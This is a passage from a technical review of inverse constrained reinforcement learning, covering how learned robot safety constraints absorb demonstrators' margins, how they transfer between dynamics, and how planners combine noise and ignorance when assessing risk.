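They then work out what an ideal learner would return. It starts without a constraint, and an entropy bonus gives its planner some chance of visiting every state. The demonstrators have the same bonus, so they visit every state outside the tube with some probability, but no state inside it. The classifier that best separates the two sets of visits assigns each state the cost

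$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{planner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{demonstrator}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ is how often each of them visits the state. This cost is infinite throughout the tube and finite everywhere else, so the learner recovers the tube after a single round.

The proof requires demonstrators to visit every state outside the tube. With a finite data set, an unvisited safe state gets the same infinite cost as a state from which the car must crash, so a constraint learned in practice includes both the tube and safe states missing from the data. Qadri and colleagues note that using demonstrations of many tasks relaxes this requirement, because together they cover more states.

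The proof also assumes that disturbances such as wind are always as harmful as possible. Random slips are not, so a fall from row 1 is not inevitable, and the demonstrators avoid that row only because the risk exceeds their limit. A constraint can therefore absorb a margin for random slips as well as one for limited brakes and steering, but the theorem covers only the margin for brakes and steering.

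In the experiments, a simulated car had to steer around a circular obstacle with a radius of 1. An agile version could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 in either direction, and a clumsy version by up to 0.7. The learner used about 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals, and a separate solver computed the true tubes. The learned constraints looked similar to the tubes, and the clumsy car's was larger. This comparison is visual, and the accuracy scores in the accompanying chart, according to its caption, compare the learned set with the obstacle rather than the tube. Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers overlooked the effect because their robots were agile, and a robot that can stop or turn almost at once has a tube barely larger than the obstacle.

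### Moving a constraint to another robot

In their survey, Liu and colleagues give generalization across environments as a reason to infer constraints. Qadri and colleagues examine whether constraints generalize when a robot plans with its own dynamics but uses a constraint learned from another robot. A constraint learned from a very agile robot transfers well because it nearly coincides with the obstacle, and the new robot's planner calculates the extra margin that robot needs. A constraint learned from a clumsy robot makes an agile one too cautious. Under such a constraint, the car with strong brakes, travelling at 20 metres per second, would have to avoid positions 20 to 40 metres from the wall, although it could still stop from there.

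They also expect too much caution when a clumsy robot uses a constraint learned from a moderately agile one, but this does not follow from their assumptions. Under their ordering, the moderate robot's tube lies inside the clumsy robot's tube, which the clumsy robot must avoid anyway, so the learned constraint adds no further restriction. Margins for random slips can add up, however. The unsteady robot that planned with its own slip rate kept an unnecessary extra row because it added its own margin to the demonstrators'. A planner can also leave too small a gap if it assumes that the learned boundary already includes all the margin it needs.

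To recover the failure set itself, Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations under several dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. In the braking example, this would keep the better car's 20 metres and remove the other 20. The most agile demonstrator therefore limits how close the result can get to the true obstacle. The intersection is also unreliable when data are scarce. If each of five learned constraints independently has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous state, their intersection has a 41% chance of missing it. Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning constraints on features that do not depend on the dynamics, such as contact with an obstacle.

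*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares transferring constraints to a new environment with transferring reward corrections. It proves that a hard constraint still prevents visits to any state-action pair that is both forbidden and tempting in both environments. A reward correction does not guarantee this, because new rewards or transitions can outweigh a fixed penalty. However, the bound on the number of samples is larger for learning constraints by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, ignoring other constants, which is 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.99.

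The tests used four small grids. The share of random actions rose from 5% in the original environments to 10% in the new ones, and the reward at the goal rose from 1 to between 2 and 15. Reward corrections led to unsafe policies in the new environments, while learned constraints reduced the cost to zero and raised the reward to the demonstrator's level. Because both the noise and the reward changed, these tests do not show how much the noise alone mattered. A fifteenfold reward could outweigh a fixed penalty even if the dynamics had stayed the same.

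The safety guarantee also doesn't cover states that the learner forbids unnecessarily. A rule that forbids row 1 meets the guarantee because it keeps robots out of the ditch. Yue and colleagues treat the quality of the resulting policy separately, with a bound that grows with the error in the learned cost and the difference between the old and new transition probabilities. They acknowledge that the safety guarantee doesn't hold for soft constraints, because new dynamics can offset a finite cost just as they can offset a penalty. The constraint still has an advantage when only the reward changes.

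Inferring a full reward does not solve the problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, under many models of demonstrator behavior, the reward remains too ambiguous to guarantee good transfer if the transition dynamics differ even slightly.

### Planning against a worst case

If the designers know the robot's dynamics will differ from those in training but don't know how, they can prepare for a range of possibilities. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) does this for known constraints by training a policy to satisfy them in perturbed versions of its environment. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024), by Xu and Liu, extends the idea to inferred constraints. They show that a mismatch between training and deployment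 can make inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements. They call the task of inferring constraints under such a mismatch Robust Constraint Inference.

Their algorithm, Adaptively Robust ICRL, represents the error in the dynamics as an opponent with its own policy. The planner and the opponent play a Markov game, in which both influence what happens next, and the planner learns a policy that withstands the opponent. The algorithm alternates between this stage and adjusting the constraint so that the robust policy matches the demonstrations. It can handle demonstrators who always take the best action and those who only favour better actions. Xu and Liu report that it works in discrete and continuous tasks. Yue and colleagues describe its scope as a predefined set of dynamics with limited variation.

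*Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017) describes the worst-case approach for ordinary rewards, in which the planner picks the policy that performs best under the least favourable model in a set of possible dynamics. Dynamics randomization instead maximizes average performance over a probability distribution of physical parameters such as mass and friction, as *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) explains.

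Suppose a new robot by the ditch slips at a rate of 5% with probability 0.9 and 15% with probability 0.1. Its average risk in row 2 is

$$0.9 \times 2.1\% + 0.1 \times 17\% \approx 3.6\%,$$

which is within the 5% limit, so a planner that averages over the two rates walks there. A worst-case planner considers only the 15% rate and walks in row 3. If later measurements make the 15% rate less probable, the average risk falls, but the worst-case plan stays the same until someone removes that rate from the set. The set thus protects against ignorance of the dynamics without measuring how great that ignorance is. The average has the opposite weakness, since a robot that does slip at 15% will fall in on 17% of its trips.

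The opponent's strength also affects which constraint the learner infers. Suppose the ditch is several rows deep, the demonstrators slipped at 5%, and the opponent has the effect of a 15% slip rate. With the true ditch as its constraint, the robust planner walks in row 3. The demonstrators walked in row 2, so the learner can match them only by moving the edge of the ditch back by a row, which makes the constraint permit a dangerous row. If the opponent is too weak, the constraint keeps part of the demonstrators' safety margin. The opponent used for inference therefore needs to resemble the noise the demonstrators faced, and the one used for deployment needs to cover the noise the robot will face.

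### Learned dynamics and invented violations

Counterfactual KKT, a method by Zhang and colleagues, needs neither known dynamics nor recorded violations. It is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the optimality equations that their simpler method uses to recover a single limit. Counterfactual KKT represents the constraint with a neural network and has to generate its own examples of forbidden behaviour.

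A second network learns to predict the next state from the demonstrators' states and actions. The program takes 24-step segments of the demonstrations and adds random noise to the actions in each to make 64 altered sequences. It runs the original and altered actions through the learned model. If an altered run earns more than the original, counting an estimate of the reward still to come, the program labels the altered run infeasible. The program then trains the constraint network to give these infeasible runs a high average cost and to satisfy a version of the optimality equations on the demonstrations.

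The label is based on the assumption that a demonstrator would have taken a better option if it had been permitted. Zhang and colleagues prove that a higher-reward run must break the constraint somewhere if the demonstrator is globally optimal and both the dynamics and the estimate of future reward are exact. They don't expect these conditions to hold exactly in practice.

In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.71 for Counterfactual KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recordings alone. For policies trained with the learned constraints on five robot tasks, the table gives the number of steps per 1,000 that broke the true constraint. It also gives the share of transitions in a mixed data set that each constraint permits.

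| Task | Violating steps, ICSDICE | Violating steps, counterfactual KKT | Permitted by the true constraint | Permitted by the constraint from counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 87.5 | 2.8 | 77% | 68% |
| Ant, joint limit | 82.3 | 15.3 | 63% | 53% |
| Hopper | 110.6 | 17.6 | 45% | 24% |
| Half-Cheetah | 83.0 | 54.3 | 51% | 36% |
| Walker | 170.1 | 74.3 | 26% | 20% |

Violations fell on every task, although the difference on Half-Cheetah is small compared with the spread over ten seeds. The constraint learner also used less data than ICSDICE, which received 200,000 additional transitions from policies that might violate the constraint. Both methods later used those transitions to train the final policies. But the learned constraint permitted fewer transitions than the true one on all five tasks, so some of the improvement in safety may come from a constraint that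 forbids too much.

One cause could be that the method labels whole runs. After one step on Half-Cheetah, none of the selected runs had broken the limit on moving backwards, but 83% had by the last step. Training raises the average cost over the whole run, so it can also mark the permitted states before a violation as forbidden. Zhang and colleagues defend the average because it gives a denser training signal, and they report that 75% to 100% of the states in selected runs were truly forbidden, depending on the task. The optimality term counteracts this mislabelling by keeping demonstrated states feasible. Without it, the learned constraint rejected every transition in the mixed data set.

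Errors in the learned dynamics affect the labels through the comparison of rewards. If the model overestimates what an altered action achieves, a harmless run appears better than the demonstration and is labeled infeasible. If the model underestimates it, the learner misses a real violation. Errors that affect the original and altered runs equally cancel out, because the program passes both through the same model. However, the model was trained only on demonstrated actions. On the robots, the added noise has a standard deviation of 2, while each action component must lie between −1 and 1. Even if the demonstrator's action is 0, about 62% of the altered components hit one of those limits, which is often far from anything in the training data.

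Zhang and colleagues checked the selected runs and found that at least 92% contained a truly forbidden state on every task. This is encouraging, but the states came from the learned model, and repeating the same actions in the simulator would show whether the robot really reaches them. Zhang and colleagues also derived a bound on how much a recovered limit changes when the weights of the dynamics network change slightly. The bound applies to the simpler method with a known form of constraint, not to counterfactual KKT, and it does not measure how far the fitted model is from the true dynamics.

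Transition noise causes a further error that more data would not remove. Zhang and colleagues fit the dynamics by minimizing squared error, so with unlimited data the model predicts the average next state. For a walker by the ditch, it would predict a steady drift of 0.05 cells per step instead of an occasional slip of a whole cell. A walker can steer against a steady drift, so row 1 would look like a reliable shortcut under this model. Because the demonstrators did not take it, the method would label it infeasible, again treating their safety margin as part of the hazard. Zhang and colleagues name dynamics uncertainty as future work. An ensemble of dynamics models could flag altered runs whose advantage depends on which model is right. However, ensemble members trained on squared error would all learn the same average, so the method would also need a model of the slips themselves.

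## How confusing the two distorts caution

The best response to a possible violation can depend on whether the risk comes from noise or from ignorance of the constraint. A planner that confuses the two may avoid a route forever when one question would have shown that it was allowed, or keep using a route because one lucky trip made it seem safe.

### Twenty runs and one shortcut

Suppose a robot has to make 20 runs and can take a shortcut or a detour each time. The detour carries a penalty of 1. The shortcut carries no penalty unless it leads to a violation, which has a probability of 0.1 and a penalty of 20. If violations come from noise, such as a slip, each run has an independent 0.1 chance of one. If the 0.1 instead reflects the robot's uncertainty about whether the shortcut crosses a forbidden cell, either every shortcut run violates the constraint or none does. The table shows the results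 of always taking the shortcut.

| | Noise | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of one crossing | 2 | 2 |
| CVaR of one crossing, α = 0.25 | 8 | 8 |
| Expected violations in 20 runs | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one violation | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Variance of the number of violations | 1.8 | 36 |
| CVaR of the total cost, α = 0.1 | 91 | 400 |

A single crossing has the same cost distribution in both columns, so its CVaR, the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes, is also the same. Only the distribution of total cost over 20 runs differs, because independent violations partly average out while a mistake about the constraint repeats in every run.

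If the robot doesn't know the rule but its planner assumes noise, the planner compares the shortcut's expected cost of 2 with the detour's certain cost of 1 and chooses the detour in all 20 runs, for a total cost of 20. Asking someone who knows the rule might cost 3. With probability 0.9 the robot would learn that the shortcut is allowed, and otherwise it would still take 20 detours, so the expected total is $3 + 0.1 \times 20 = 5$. A planner that assumes noise would not ask, because in its model no answer would change the plan.

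The robot could also cross once and observe the result. The expected total is then $0.1 \times (20 + 19) = 3.9$, which is even lower than with the query, but crossing has a 10% chance of causing the violation the robot is trying to avoid.

The opposite error is to mistake noise for ignorance. After one clean crossing, the planner treats the route as safe and uses it for the remaining 19 runs, at an expected cost of 38, compared with 19 for taking the detour each time. Even if the planner switches to the detour after the first violation, its expected cost is 27.6.

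The robot can learn only slowly from crossings which case it is in. The first crossing is clean with probability 0.9 in both cases, so a clean one provides no evidence either way. Each later clean crossing multiplies the odds in favour of ignorance by 10/9. If the odds start even, 20 clean crossings in a row bring them to only about 7 to 1. The planner therefore has to get the distinction from another source, such as demonstrations that record whether people steered into a cell or slipped into it.

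### Three planning rules

Let $\theta$ be a possible constraint, $\mathcal{D}$ the demonstrations, and $C_\theta(\tau)$ the cost of run $\tau$ if $\theta$ is the true constraint. A planner with budget $\varepsilon$ can average over everything:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid \mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[C_\theta(\tau)\big] \le \varepsilon .$$

It can apply one risk measure to the joint distribution of constraints and runs:

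$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}^{(\theta,\tau)}\big[C_\theta(\tau)\big] \le \varepsilon .$$

Or it can nest one limit inside another, requiring an acceptable CVaR under each constraint in a share $1-\delta$ of the posterior:

$$P_{\theta \mid \mathcal{D}}\Big(\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}\big[C_\theta(\tau) \mid \theta\big] \le \varepsilon\Big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

The nested rule has separate settings for noise ($\alpha$) and ignorance ($\delta$). The table applies the rules to one crossing of the shortcut, with $\alpha = 0.25$ throughout.

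| Rule | Noise | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Average, ε = 5 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Joint, ε = 5 | Refused | Refused |
| Nested, ε = 5, δ = 0.2 | Refused | Allowed |
| Nested, ε = 10, δ = 0.05 | Allowed | Refused |

Only the nested rule can treat the two cases differently here, and its settings determine which one it allows. Ma, Chen and Xu (2024) develop this kind of nesting for Markov decision processes in *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control*. Their inner measure covers the randomness that remains once the parameters are known, and their outer measure, which can be a quantile, covers the posterior over those parameters. The policy can change as the posterior changes. Subramanian and colleagues use a confidence level that resembles the outer part of this rule, but they apply it to one trajectory at a time.

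The quantile in the nested rule ignores how large the losses beyond it are. With $\delta = 0.2$, the rule allows the shortcut in the ignorance case whether a violation brings a loss of 20 or 20,000, because the bad constraint falls within the share that the rule leaves out. The quantile can also be hard to compute. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, notes that optimizing a percentile over possible models is NP-hard in general, and describes an alternative that draws $N$ models from the posterior and plans for the $k$ worst. With suitable choices of $k$ and $N$, this approximates a CVaR over models, which accounts for the size of the loss.

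Another family of methods averages over noise first and applies a risk measure only across models, which makes a planner cautious only about uncertainty that more data could resolve. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the CVaR of the expected return, and *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) starts from the general form $\rho_\theta\{\mathbb{E}[C_\theta]\}$, where $\rho$ is a risk measure. At $\alpha = 0.25$, this approach gives the shortcut a risk of 2 if the danger comes from noise and 8 if it comes from ignorance.

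A nested CVaR can be larger or smaller than the joint CVaR. Besbes and Rieger (2026) point this out in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* for uncertainty that comes from the training sample, and the same holds for a posterior. Suppose a cell has a 0.1 chance of being forbidden and the robot has a 0.1 chance of slipping into it, so a cost of 20 has probability 0.01. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the joint CVaR is 2. The nested CVaR is 20 because it takes the worst tenth of runs under the worst tenth of constraints, so a user who sets both levels to 0.1 is in effect planning for the worst 1%.

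The joint CVaR can also exceed the nested value. Suppose the cost is always 30 under one constraint, while under another, equally probable constraint it is 100 with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the joint CVaR is 37 and the nested value is 30.

### One variance for noise and ignorance

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) argue in *One Risk to Rule Them All* for treating both kinds of uncertainty alike. They study offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and must avoid actions the recordings don't cover. Their algorithm, 1R2R, trains an ensemble of models of the environment. When it generates practice runs, it draws several possible next states from the ensemble and makes the bad ones more likely. 1R2R therefore avoids actions whose outcomes vary widely, whether because the world is noisy or because the models' predictions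 differ.

They show the effect with normally distributed transitions. Let $\sigma_A$ be the standard deviation within each model, $\sigma_E$ the standard deviation of the models' means, and $K$ the rate at which value changes with the next state. The risk-adjusted value of an action is then

$$\text{mean value} \;-\; |K|\,\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2},$$

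where the fraction is the one in the earlier CVaR formula for a normal distribution. The square root is where noise counts as ignorance. An action that the data describe perfectly but that has $\sigma_A = 3$ gets the same penalty as a noiseless action on which the models disagree by $\sigma_E = 3$.

Combining the two uncertainties under one square root also distorts the value of information. With $\sigma_A = 4$ and $\sigma_E = 3$, the penalty $\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2}$ is 5. Removing all the epistemic uncertainty would lower it by 1, to 4. In a place without noise, the same information would lower it by 3, to 0. A planner that judged queries by how much they reduce this penalty would therefore undervalue them in noisy places.

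The practice runs merge the two kinds of uncertainty in another way. At every step, 1R2R draws the next state from the average of its models, so a fact that is fixed but unknown is treated as if it were decided at random each time. In the shortcut example, a robot practising 20 crossings in such a model would meet at least one violation in 88% of its practice sets, even if in reality either every crossing caused a violation or none did. The model's posterior also stays fixed, so the agent has nothing to gain from a query. That suits the offline setting, where nobody can collect more data.

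Rigter and his co-authors tested 1R2R on tasks with random outcomes and scored it by the average return over the worst tenth of runs. The table gives means and standard deviations over five seeds, and higher scores are better. The second row uses a single model, so only the aversion to noise remains. CODAC, an earlier algorithm, lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions and separately learns a distribution of returns to account for noise.

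| Method | Currency exchange | HIV treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 ± 1.9 | 53.9 ± 0.5 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 61.3 ± 3.0 | 47.3 ± 12.4 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 ± 4.6 | 41.2 ± 21.9 |
| CODAC | 67.6 ± 0.4 | 26.7 ± 0.9 |

The combined approach is simpler and can clearly compete. But CODAC, unlike 1R2R, also has no model of the environment, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two kinds of uncertainty. The ensemble's contribution is small relative to the spread on both tasks, though training became unstable without it on some deterministic robot tasks. 1R2R also did badly on some mixed data sets. On a walking robot with strong disturbances, it scored 10.8, while a method with no risk aversion scored 60.2.

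Rigter and colleagues use a single measure because, intuitively, a poor outcome is worth avoiding whatever its cause. They leave adjusting for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately to future work, and suggest it might matter if the estimates of either are poorly calibrated. If the total is right and only the split is wrong, a single measure has an advantage because it stays correct for one run.

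### One risk measure with a changing belief

A single risk measure does not have to merge the two kinds in the planner's model. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, apply one CVaR to the total return but let the agent update its belief about the environment as it acts. They prove that this CVaR equals the expected return against an adversary who can make both bad environments and bad transitions more probable. For every possible environment $\theta$ and history, the adversary's choices must satisfy

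$$u(\theta)\,\prod_t v_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \le \frac{1}{\alpha},$$

where $u$ multiplies the probability of the environment and $v_\theta$ the probability of each transition in it. At $\alpha = 0.25$ the adversary can raise the shortcut's 0.1 chance of a violation to 0.4, by quadrupling either the chance that the cell is forbidden or the chance of a slip. This is why the joint CVaR of a single crossing is 8 in both cases.

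Over many runs, however, the belief matters. The next table shows the CVaR of the total cost of all 20 runs in the ignorance case.

| Plan | Expected total | CVaR, α = 0.25 | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always detour | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Pay 3 to ask, then choose | 5 | 11 | 23 |
| Cross once, then choose | 3.9 | 15.6 | 39 |
| Always cross | 40 | 160 | 400 |

A risk-neutral planner tries the shortcut once, a moderately cautious one asks, and a very cautious one always takes the detour. If the danger is noise, detours are best at all three levels of caution. One risk measure therefore produces sensible plans in both cases, as long as the planner applies it to the whole series of runs and its model records which uncertainty persists from run to run. This is the best argument against separate risk settings, but it does not support merging the two kinds of uncertainty in the model.

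Their experiments include a betting game that shows what happens when a planner merges the two. The agent starts with 10 units of money and may bet in each of six rounds. It does not know the chance of winning, and its prior is a Beta(10/11, 1/11) distribution with a mean of 0.91. One of the planners replaced this distribution with its mean, which treats uncertainty about the odds as randomness in each round. The probability of losing all six rounds is then about one in 1.8 million, compared with 1.9% under the full prior, which allows for a game that the agent almost always loses.

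Rigter and colleagues evaluated each planner over 2,000 games, drawing a new chance of winning for each game. Over the worst 3% of games, the planner that used the mean had an average return of 0, while the one that kept the full belief averaged 9.98, nearly all of its starting money, because it hardly bet. They attribute the first planner's failure to underestimating the chance of repeated losses. When the planners instead optimized for the worst 20% of games, a milder aim, their returns were much closer, at 19.3 for the mean and 20.1 for the full belief, with standard errors of about 1.

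In a second test, a car crossed a town where the usual travel time on each of four types of road was unknown. Over the worst 20% of trips, the planner that used the full belief scored 27.8 and the one that used the mean scored 20.4. Caution lowered the expected return, which was 38.3 for the full-belief planner and 50.2 for a planner that ignored risk. Both tests had uncertain dynamics and known rewards, so there was no constraint to infer.

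### Q-values that average over both

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* brings joint treatment closer to constraint inference. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, do not infer an explicit constraint. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, puts doubt about safety directly into the Q-value, the expected total reward after taking an action in a state. A classifier gives each state a score $\phi(s)$ between 0 and 1 for how much it resembles the demonstrated states, and the reward at each step becomes

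$$\phi(s)\,r(s,a) + \big(1-\phi(s)\big)\log \phi(s).$$

The Q-value then averages this quantity over the random transitions, so one number contains both the noise and the doubt.

The formula does not weight the two kinds of uncertainty equally. Suppose one action always leads to a state with $\phi = 0.5$. The task reward there has a weight of one half, and the penalty is $0.5 \log 0.5 \approx -0.35$. Another action is equally likely to lead to a state with $\phi = 0.99$ or $\phi = 0.01$. The average weight on the task reward is still one half, but the average penalty is −2.28, more than six times as large. The formula thus penalizes an even chance of reaching a familiar or an unfamiliar state much more than certain arrival in a doubtful one. The logarithm sets this ratio, and the user cannot adjust it separately.

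A middling score is also ambiguous, because it can reflect either ample evidence or none. The classifier learns to tell demonstrated states from the agent's own, using equal numbers of each. Its ideal output is therefore 0.5 for any state that the demonstrators and the agent visit equally often, even if the demonstrators went there thousands of times. SafeQIL partly compensates by capping the Q-values of unfamiliar states with values from demonstrated ones.

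Papadopoulos and Vouros had people control simulated robots with a keyboard to collect 40 demonstrations per task, none of which incurred a safety cost. The table gives average reward and safety cost over three seeds, with 40 test runs each.

| Task | No constraint: reward, cost | Variational ICRL: reward, cost | SafeQIL: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 27.5, 49.2 | 21.9, 63.0 | 5.3, 34.2 |
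| Circle within boundaries | 58.8, 392.2 | 26.3, 5.5 | 27.1, 29.3 |
| Press a button | 19.5, 299.3 | −14.1, 34.7 | −3.8, 70.1 |
| Push an object | 1.5, 245.4 | −9.1, 55.8 | −0.6, 57.2 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than an unconstrained agent on every task. Variational ICRL had a lower cost than SafeQIL on three of the four, but often sacrificed task performance. The spread was sometimes very large, with a standard deviation of 73 around SafeQIL's cost of 70 on the button task. Papadopoulos and Vouros removed parts of SafeQIL one at a time, but did not test a version that handles transition noise and doubt about safety separately. Their results show that mixing the two can produce useful policies, but not that mixing them does no harm.

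### Experiments that keep the two apart

The closest comparison of rules for combining the two uncertainties comes from outside constraint inference. In *SENTINEL*, Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021) trained an ensemble of four distributional critics to drive on a simulated five-lane highway with ten other cars. Their nested version computed a CVaR within each critic and then another CVaR across the critics. The "additive" version averaged across the critics, so it was risk-averse toward aleatoric uncertainty but risk-neutral toward epistemic uncertainty.

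Over 20 training runs, the nested version crashed 341 times on average and the additive version 646 times, with standard errors of 44 and 128. The same ensemble without risk aversion crashed 617 times. Caution about noise alone therefore made no detectable difference, while adding caution about ignorance roughly halved the crashes. Clements and colleagues' method, which uses variances for both kinds of uncertainty, crashed 1,061 times, but it also uses a different kind of critic. None of these agents applied one CVaR to the pooled distribution of all the critics, so the experiment does not show whether nesting beats that joint rule.

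Besbes and Rieger explain that the outer average is a problem because averaging separately computed CVaRs omits the additional tail risk that comes from not knowing which case applies. For the shortcut under ignorance, the CVaR is 0 under 90% of the posterior and 20 under the rest, so the average is 2, but the joint CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$ is 8. In their numerical examples of decisions based on samples, the omitted part made up about 74% to 97% of the excess risk compared with a decision-maker who knows the true distribution. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty therefore doesn't protect a planner that then averages over one of them.

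More recently, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) controlled the two kinds of uncertainty with separate parameters in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*. They use CVaR for bad outcomes. For ignorance, they use a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that are plausible given the data. They tested this on a driving task with a short route across three hazard cells. The route has the better expected reward, but a car that takes it crashes on about 27% of drives.

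The planner saw each hazard cell only a limited number of times. When the data contained no crash, a planner that used CVaR with the observed crash rate estimated the risk as zero and took the short route, much like the robot that trusted one clean crossing. If the three cells are equally dangerous, each has a crash probability of about 0.1, and five observations of each would contain no crash 21% of the time. With the credal set, the planner never crashed, however few observations it had.

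This is good evidence for modelling epistemic uncertainty, but not for keeping it separate from aleatoric uncertainty. A joint planner with a flat prior on each cell's crash probability would estimate that probability at 1/7 after five crash-free observations. That implies a crash on 37% of drives, so the joint planner could also avoid the route. Löhr and colleagues did not include such a planner in this test.

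*SEVI* (2026) describes a robot controller that switches to a recovery action when it predicts danger or when its prediction is based on too little data. Using both signals led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than using predicted risk alone, and 31.1% fewer than using epistemic uncertainty alone. The two signals evidently carry different information, although this comparison also doesn't include a controller that merges them into a single score.

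None of these experiments infers the constraint from demonstrations. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare treating the two uncertainties jointly with treating them separately when constraints are inferred, so the claim that separation improves constraint inference remains untested. A direct test would give the same posterior over constraints to three planners, each following one of the three rules, and score them over whole series of runs, since the difference may not show in a single run.

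### When the distinction changes the plan

Engineers have long argued about whether the labels matter. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) ties the label to whether the modeller sees a way to reduce the uncertainty. A report by PNNL, a US national laboratory, mentions the view that an ambiguous label is unimportant if it doesn't affect the conclusions relevant to a decision. By that standard, the label doesn't matter for a robot that will cross once, can't ask anyone and decides only by the total risk of that crossing.

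Repeating the task changes this. Over $n$ runs, a query that costs 3 gives an expected total cost of $3 + 0.1n$, while always taking the detour costs $n$, so querying is better if there are at least four runs. Trying the shortcut once is better than always detouring if there are at least three. If 20 robots must set out at the same moment, none can learn from another's crossing, but a query beforehand still helps all of them.

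The distinction also matters to someone who tolerates one kind of risk more than the other. Suppose a warehouse can cope with at most five violations in 20 runs. Its chance of exceeding that limit is 1.1% under noise and 10% under ignorance. If another warehouse would have to close after a single violation, its chance of staying open is 12% under noise and 90% under ignorance. Ignorance is therefore the greater danger for the first warehouse and noise for the second, although the expected number of violations is the same in all four cases.

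Separate settings work only if the estimates behind them measure noise and ignorance. If a learned rule already includes the demonstrators' safety margin, lowering $\delta$ to be safer about the constraint can only push the robot further from the hazard than necessary.
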